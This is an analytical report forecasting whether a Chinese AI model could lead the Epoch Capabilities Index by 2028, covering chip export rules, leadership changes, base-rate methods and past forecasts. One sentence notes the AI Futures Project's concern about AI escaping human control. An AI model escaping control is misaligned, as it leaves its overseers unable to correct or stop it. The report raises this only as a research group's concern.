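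The rule took effect four days later. It requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent company, in China or another country under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because chips might be diverted, it also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except those to some American-owned customers.

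Cornelißen reports that the threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips or 330 of the newer B200s. That is very little for a leading developer. At 40% of their maximum speed, 750 H100s would need more than seven months to do the computation Epoch estimates for Kimi K2.5, and about seven years for GPT-5. A company could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several data centres, but training one model across all of them would be harder.

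Two Chinese developers already expect delays. Z.ai has moved its target for releasing GLM-5.5 from November to the end of the year, and the new restrictions could push it to early 2027 or later. If Moonshot loses all its overseas computing power, the time between its main models could grow from six months to twelve or more, which would put Kimi K4 in mid-2027. These reports come from unnamed insiders. Cornelißen also lists American companies' new protections against distillation as a cause of the delays, so it will be hard to tell how much of any slowdown the restrictions caused.

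A longer release cycle lets a developer fall further behind between releases, even if each new model comes out as close to the frontier as the last. The lag of Soviet copies of IBM computers grew between releases in the same way. Kimi K3 came out a little over four months behind the frontier. Moonshot's lag would grow to about ten months before its next release with a six-month cycle, and to about 16 months with a twelve-month cycle.

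China's overall lag would grow by less, because other companies release models in between. From January 2025 to July 2026, the lead among Chinese models on the ECI changed hands ten times between DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, often by margins too small to be meaningful. But if all four depend on rented chips, the rule could slow them all at once.

### Changes of lead among companies

Only three companies have held the top ECI score since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and all are American. (Google's AI division is partly based in London.)

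| Leader | Took the lead with | Date | Time in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 12 months |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 6 weeks |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 10 weeks |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 12 weeks |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | September 2024 | 7 months |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI | o3 | April 2025 | 7 months |
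| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 3 weeks |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 6 months |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | At least 9 weeks |

The lead changed hands nine times in 41 months, or about once every four and a half months. But OpenAI was ahead for 82% of that time, compared with 15% for Anthropic and 3% for Google. The first four times OpenAI lost the lead, it was back in front within twelve weeks. When the data ended, it had not regained the lead from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

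Some of these changes may not be real. Claude 3 Opus led by only 0.3 points, far less than the margin of error. Claude Fable 5 took first place by a single point, ProPakistani reported at the time. Larger jumps, such as the nearly 7 points OpenAI gained with its first reasoning models, are more reliable.

### Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral

Other companies have had several reversals and two quick recoveries since 2024. The table shows how many months each company took to match GPT-4 and how far it was behind the record on three later dates. It uses only models that Epoch has scored.

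| Company | Months to match GPT-4 | Gap, 1 September 2024 | Gap, 1 August 2025 | Gap, 13 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Google | 14 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Meta | 16 | 1 | 14 | 7 |
| Mistral (France) | 16 | 3 | 12 | 20 |
| Alibaba (China) | 18 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| xAI | 21 | No score | 1 | 6 |
| DeepSeek (China) | 21 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Moonshot (China) | 28 | No score | 7 | 5 |

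Google had led much of the research behind language models, and its researchers published the design that nearly all these models use. But in May 2023 its best model was more than 11 points behind GPT-4. Google took almost two years to regain the lead, held it for two weeks, and later led for another three weeks. By August 2026 it was 5 points behind again. Google's newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, has since come first in Surge AI's test of spreadsheet work, scoring 38% to the 30% of the runner-up, Claude Opus 5.5.

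Meta nearly caught up in July 2024, when Llama 3.1 scored 1 point less than the best model. Its next major release, Llama 4, scored only 4 points higher about nine months later, while the best score rose by nearly 15. Meta reorganised its AI work and hired researchers from its rivals, but Epoch has no scores for any new Meta model over the following year. By early April 2026, Meta's best released model was 19 months behind the frontier. Meta then released Muse Spark, which was less than five months behind.

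A company can replace its best AI model in a day, but a national economy can't recover that quickly because its income depends on its whole stock of factories, skills and institutions. The work behind Muse Spark took much longer than a day, but a forecaster looking only at released models in March 2026 would have thought Meta was falling further behind.

xAI, founded in 2023, rose faster than any other American latecomer. It was about 6 points behind in December 2024 and less than 1 point behind when it released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch's estimates suggest that Grok 4 used more computation than any other model for which Epoch gives a figure. But xAI never took the lead, and it was more than 8 points behind when it released Grok 4.5 a year later. Its computing power helped it catch up quickly but was not enough to keep it close.

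Mistral is the clearest case of reversal. In July 2024 the French company was within 3 points of the record, closer than any Chinese developer. Two years later the best of its models with a score was 20 points behind, about level with the frontier of 20 months earlier. Mistral was one of the few companies outside the United States and China to come near the frontier.

Besides OpenAI, seven companies have led or come within 3 points of the record: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Only Anthropic and Google took the lead, a success rate of 29%. The other five were further behind in August 2026 than at their closest. Narrowing the cutoff to 2 points leaves Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and raises the rate to 50%. The sample is very small, and all five companies that fell back are still trying to take the lead.

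The lead has changed hands nine times among American companies but has never gone to a Chinese one. The American companies buy similar chips, raise money from many of the same investors and hire one another's researchers, so a good idea rarely stays with one company for long. Chinese companies can learn from published research and from the models themselves, but they have less access to those chips and researchers. The nine changes are therefore weak evidence of how soon a Chinese company might take the lead.

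## Which past cases can inform forecasts of AI leadership

Chinese AI developers resemble several groups of past followers, and those groups have different records. About half of very fast-growing economies kept gaining on the United States after they slowed down. About half of nuclear weapons programmes produced a weapon. Two of the seven AI companies that came within 3 points of the record on Epoch AI's index went on to take the lead, but no Chinese model has led the index since 2023. A forecaster has to decide which group is the right comparison before using any of these figures to estimate whether China will take the lead in AI.

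### One event, many base rates

Any event belongs to many classes, and each class can have a different base rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach suggested using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. But narrower classes contain fewer cases, and the narrowest contains only the event itself.

One compromise is to start with a narrow class and move its rate towards that of a broader one:

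estimate = (s + k × r) / (n + k)

Here, s is the number of successes among the n cases in the narrow class, r is the success rate in the broader class, and k is the number of narrow cases the broader rate counts as. Suppose 2 of 7 close followers took the lead, and a broader group of followers succeeded half the time. If the broader rate counts as three cases, the estimate is (2 + 3 × 0.5) / (7 + 3), or 35%. The less the broader group resembles the case at hand, the smaller k should be.

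The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in *Intuitive Prediction* (1979) that people planning a project focus on its details and neglect how similar projects turned out. They advised forecasters to look up the results of a suitable class of similar cases, make their own estimate, and then move it towards the class average. The less predictable the outcome, the further they should move it.

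In the 1970s Kahneman joined a team writing a school textbook, which its members expected to finish in about two years. A curriculum expert on the team then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken at least seven years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish expert on large projects, turned this advice into a method called reference class forecasting. He and his colleagues found that, on average, rail projects cost 45% more than planned and road projects 20% more. Planners can add an allowance for such overruns to a new project's budget. The method works well for railways because there are many of them and their costs are easy to compare.

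The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran forecasting tournaments on world events. Volunteers who had less than an hour of training, including in how to look for comparison classes, were about 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained ones. The best forecasters usually started with a base rate, adjusted it for the details of the case, and compared several approaches to the question.

This research supports starting with a base rate and trying more than one reference class. It is less helpful for choosing between reference classes that all contain few cases, as they do for changes of technological leadership.

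### Testing the past cases

Six questions help to show how much a past record can contribute to a forecast of AI leadership:

- Did success mean overtaking a leader that was still improving?
- Did followers catch up in the same way, by copying, hiring and doing their own research?
- Were the lag and the pace of change similar?
- Does the record include failures as well as successes?
- Does it contain enough independent cases?
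- Did other countries deny the follower important inputs?

The answers in the table are rough judgements.

| Past record | Same outcome | Same mechanism | Similar lag and pace | Failures counted | Enough cases | Inputs denied | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-income economies | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Very fast growers | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No | Warning against extrapolation |
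| Soviet economy | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | None |
| Japan's economy | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No | None |
| Nuclear weapons and satellites | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Forecasts about fixed goals |
| Soviet computers | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Limits of copying |
| Industries where the lead changed | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | Upper limit on how often leads change |
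| Chinese industries | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Forecasts of China's chip supply |
| AI companies since 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Size of sudden gains and losses |
| Chinese AI models since 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Starting point |

National incomes provide the most cases but are the least comparable to AI leadership. Many countries can become rich at the same time, but only one can have the best AI model. A country's income also depends on its whole workforce, while a single company can build a record-setting model. The history of fast-growing countries is still a useful warning that unusually rapid gains tend to slow down, but it doesn't give a probability of overtaking.

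The Soviet Union and Japan are single cases, so neither can show how often catch-up stalls or reverses. Much of Japan's relative decline came from its ageing population, which has no equivalent in AI models. Soviet computing is more relevant, because Soviet engineers were also working under export controls and copying technology that kept advancing. Their experience suggests that a follower can stay close by copying alone but can't take the lead that way.

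Nuclear weapons and satellite programmes had fixed goals, so they are a better guide to whether China will reproduce what American models can already do. Chinese models had matched 15 of the 18 American records by August 2026.

The industries that Lee and Malerba studied are the closest match to a change in AI leadership, but they were chosen because their leadership had changed, so they can't show how often that happens. The Chinese industries are most useful for forecasting when China will make its own advanced chips, which would affect AI in the 2030s more than in the next two years.

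The record of Chinese AI models meets every criterion for a useful comparison except having enough cases. It covers one pair of countries over four years, and the quarterly observations are not independent, because a company that leads in one quarter often leads in the next.

It also reflects export controls with large gaps. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes how TSMC made about 3 million AI chip dies for Huawei through a proxy company. Together, the dies had about as much computing power as 1 million Nvidia H100s. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved another $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. If the United States closes these routes, the past four years will be a less reliable guide to the future.

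### Gaps of decades and gaps of months

China is about 56 years behind the United States in income per person, measured in PPP terms, and its AI models have been about seven months behind. To match American income within two years, China would have to more than triple its own. To close a seven-month lag in AI over the same period, Chinese models would have to make 31 months of frontier progress in 24 months, which is about 1.3 times the frontier's pace. The frontier has recently gained 14 points a year on the ECI, so Chinese models would have to gain about 18.

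That is possible, but it is faster than China's recent pace. The best Chinese score rose by about 12 points a year between the releases of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026.

Short lags also make luck and timing more important. A good year for the Chinese economy hardly changes an income gap of 56 years, but one strong model can halve the gap in AI in a day, and the leader's next release can restore it. A forecast of income should therefore concentrate on long-run growth rates, while a two-year forecast of AI leadership should give more weight to how much the gap varies between releases.

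### Will a Chinese model top the ECI by the end of 2028?

Suppose we want to forecast whether any Chinese model will have the highest ECI score at any time in the eight quarters from January 2027 to December 2028. Epoch AI confirms that American developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023. Its scores stop in mid-August 2026, but American models also led other broad rankings that autumn, so it is reasonable to count no quarters with a Chinese lead among the sixteen from 2023 through 2026.

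Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance of something that hasn't happened yet. After s successes in n trials, it puts the chance of success in the next trial at (s + 1) / (n + 2). Here that is 1/18, or about 6%. The estimate falls slightly after each further quarter without a Chinese lead, so the chance of eight more such quarters is

17/18 × 18/19 × … × 24/25 = 17/25 = 68%.

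The chance of a Chinese lead at some point is therefore 32%. Counting only the 14 quarters that the ECI data fully cover raises it to 35%.

This figure's weakness is that it depends only on the lengths of the past record and the forecast period, so Laplace's rule would also give France or Brazil 32%. It does not reflect that Chinese models are close behind, or that they have never come within 2 points of the record.

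The result also depends on what the forecaster assumes before looking at the record. A more general version of the formula is

chance = m / (n + b + m),

where n is the number of past quarters without success, m is the number of future quarters, and b is larger for a forecaster who expects leads to change rarely. Laplace's rule sets b at 1. In the four industries for which Lee and Malerba date two changes of leader, the changes were about 13 years, or 53 quarters, apart on average. Setting b at 52 builds in that rate and lowers the chance to 11%. This may be too low for AI, where new products appear much faster than new steelworks.

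Statisticians also use Jeffreys' prior, which puts more weight than Laplace's rule on an event being very rare or very common. It gives 18%. A forecaster could instead count record-setting models. All 18 so far have been American, and at the pace since September 2024 there would be about 14 more in two years. Laplace's rule then gives a 42% chance that at least one of those 14 won't be American.

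The choice of leaderboard matters even more. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that American and Chinese models have traded the top places on the chat leaderboard Arena since early 2025. The Next Web (2026) gives a more modest example from the index, in which DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025. By contrast, State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* reports that no Chinese model had taken and held first place on Arena. Both reports can be right if a brief tie counts as sharing the lead. Counting the tie as one success in sixteen quarters raises the forecast for Arena to 55%.

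The forecast should be adjusted for computing power only if China's shortage of chips changes. The United States has about nine times as much computing power as China, according to Parrack (2026) in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in a year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. But Chinese developers were already short of chips during the sixteen quarters in the record, so lowering the forecast because of the same shortage would count it twice.

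The American rule of November 2026 may be such a change, because losing rented chips could double the time between Moonshot's main models. If all Chinese developers made half as many attempts, eight quarters would count as only four, and Laplace's rule would give 4/21, or 19%. If looser controls doubled the number of attempts, Laplace's rule would give 48%.

All these methods record only whether a Chinese model led, but the size of the gap is more informative. Between January 2025 and July 2026, 12 models set a new Chinese record on the ECI. On their release dates, they trailed the American record by 2.7 to 9.2 points, with an average of 5.9 and a standard deviation of 2.1. If future gaps follow a normal distribution with the same average and spread, each new Chinese record has about a 0.2% chance of also being a world record. With about 16 such releases in two years, the chance that at least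 one sets a world record is 3%. Allowing for the uncertainty in estimating the average and spread from only 12 models raises that chance to as much as 14%.

| Method | Chance of a Chinese lead by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, 16 quarters | 32% |
| Laplace's rule, 18 record-setting models | 42% |
| Jeffreys' prior | 18% |
| Prior from industries where the lead changed | 11% |
| Laplace's rule, half as many Chinese attempts | 19% |
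| Size of past gaps | 3% to 14% |
| Laplace's rule, chat leaderboard with one past success | 55% |

For the ECI, the method based on past gaps deserves the most weight because it uses the most relevant information. But it assumes that the next two years will resemble the last two, so it leaves out the chance that American companies slow down, that China obtains many more chips, or that a Chinese company makes a major discovery. A Chinese model could also rank first because of measurement error. Allowing for these possibilities, about 15% seems a reasonable forecast of the chance that a Chinese model ranks first, though the choice between 10% and 20% is a matter of judgement.

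### How AI research by AI could widen the lead

None of the historical leaders could use its product to do most of the research on its next product. If AI models take over much of AI research, the company with the best models may improve them fastest.

This would not automatically make the lag longer. If a Chinese developer reached each stage seven months after an American one, it would stay seven months behind however fast the frontier moved. But the difference in ability would grow, from about 8 points when the frontier rises by 14 points a year to about 16 when it rises by 28.

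The lag grows only if the follower also takes longer to get through each stage, which could happen if it has fewer chips. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, and that this may make the American company's research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. Without copying, the Chinese company's lag would grow by 1 − 1/1.9, or about 0.47 months, every month. A seven-month lag would grow to about 18 months after two years.

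AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* adds a reason chips could matter more once AI does the research. A company can run many copies of a good AI researcher, but they all need computing power for their experiments. In the project's model, having 1,000 times as many top-level researchers makes progress only 25 times faster. China's larger supply of human scientists would then be a small advantage.

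The lag did not grow in this way between 2024 and mid-2026, although American companies had far more chips throughout. Copying may have offset this advantage, or AI may only recently have become useful enough in research to affect the lag.

Evidence from late 2026 is mixed on whether American companies are pulling ahead again. 祁 (2026) argues in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that self-improving AI may be helping them do so. In the Artificial Analysis ranking that 祁 cites, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 and comes twelfth. But the same Kimi model had ranked fourth before Artificial Analysis changed its tests in late October, adding harder and more practical tasks and more unpublished questions. Much of the drop therefore reflects the change in tests, although the new ones may be closer to the work that matters.

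The gap in Arena ratings between the best American and Chinese models has not changed. Claude Opus 4.6 led the best Chinese model by 39 points in March 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Kimi K3 by 39 points in late November, according to figures in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Kimi K3 ranked only 22nd, but ranks can exaggerate small differences when many American models have similar ratings.

### How copying could keep the lead small

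AI may be unusually easy to copy compared with technologies such as jet engines, because developers can distil a rival's model by training their own on its outputs. AI Futures Project points out that they also read one another's papers and hire one another's researchers. It expects this to keep the main companies in both countries within about a year of each other.

Theft could close the gap even faster. Parrack warns that the American lead is "functionally illusory" if China can steal a trained model's parameters or copy the methods behind it. The risk is serious, but theft would not necessarily put China ahead, because a perfect copy of the best released model would only match it. To take the lead, a Chinese company would have to improve the stolen model or steal one that its American owner had not yet released.

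When Moonshot releases an open-weight model, other Chinese developers can build on it without repeating the training, and American companies can study it. Open weights therefore help followers stay close more than they help any one company take the lead.

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American leaders with dozens of strong Chinese developers. More developers mean more chances of an exceptional model. If the scores of equally capable developers vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, going from three developers to 12 raises the expected best score by a little over 2 points. That is less than half of Kimi K3's gap at release, and the benefit is smaller if the extra developers are weaker or share the same limited chip supply.

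A deliberate slowdown in America could matter more. Parrack notes that the heads of several American AI companies have called for slower development, and that OpenAI cancelled the release of one model. A Chinese company could then top the ECI while American companies had better models they hadn't released.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate abilities that China develops with its own chips, researchers and data from those it gets from America through distillation, smuggled chips or espionage. If Chinese developers rely mainly on American models, they would slow down soon after the Americans did. If they could keep up their current pace alone, a seven-month American pause would be long enough for them to catch up. The past lag can't show which is closer to the truth, because the American frontier kept moving throughout.

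### Published forecasts and how they have done

In a May 2025 commentary, RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, predicted that China would "likely match" American models that year. In July, a model from Alibaba came within 2.7 points of the best American model on the ECI, which was less than the margin of error. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5. By the end of the year, the best Chinese model was almost 9 points behind, so the forecast was wrong unless a brief near-tie counts as a match.

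RAND argued that matching a rival's best model would matter less than having more total computing power, because a country with more chips can run more AI workers. It explained that export controls limit a whole industry more than any one training run, since a company can concentrate its chips on its best model. That is a good reason to forecast the best model and the wider use of AI separately.

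The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes scenarios about advanced AI, forecast in 2025 that China would stay three to six months behind America through 2028. It estimated that America had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15%, but expected China to concentrate two-thirds of its chips in one national project. The actual lag has averaged about seven months, so the forecast has been slightly too favourable to China, though much closer than a forecast of parity would have been.

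The project says it is mainly concerned about AI escaping human control and would prefer an international agreement to a race. It also argues that time favours China. It expects America's lead to shrink to almost nothing by 2030 if enforcement of export controls is weak, and to remain large until 2035 or later if enforcement is strong.

State of AI, an annual report by Nathan Benaich, who invests in AI companies, predicted that a Chinese company would take first place on a major leaderboard. The leaderboard had to be a broad one, such as Arena or Artificial Analysis, and the lead had to survive routine updates. No Chinese company appears to have met that test by October 2026, when the prediction was due for grading. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) counts DeepSeek-R1 as fulfilling an earlier prediction that an open model would surpass OpenAI's o1.

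Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives two scenarios. If the American government tightens export controls and stops Chinese companies from distilling American models, Anthropic thinks an American lead of 12 to 24 months is possible. If the government doesn't act, Chinese companies could stay close or move ahead. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

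Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for the policies that produce the better outcome in its scenarios. Its argument could still be right, but the chip figures deserve more weight than the scenarios. The paper also noted in May that Chinese developers seemed to be moving away from open weights, but two months later Moonshot released Kimi K3 with open weights.

*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns that, in the shorter term, export controls and measures against distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

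| Forecast | Date | Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | May 2025 | China likely to match American models in 2025 | Wrong on the ECI, apart from a near-tie in July |
| AI Futures Project | 2025 | China 3–6 months behind through 2028 | Lag slightly longer than forecast so far |
| State of AI | 2025 | Chinese company first on a major leaderboard within a year | Apparently wrong |
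| Anthropic | May 2026 | American lead of 12–24 months possible by 2028 if the government acts | Too early to judge |
| Ahmed | November 2026 | China up to 9 months behind | Too early to judge |

Prediction markets such as Polymarket have usually used Arena's ratings to settle bets on which AI model is best, so their prices are a poor guide to the ECI, where the gap has been harder to close.
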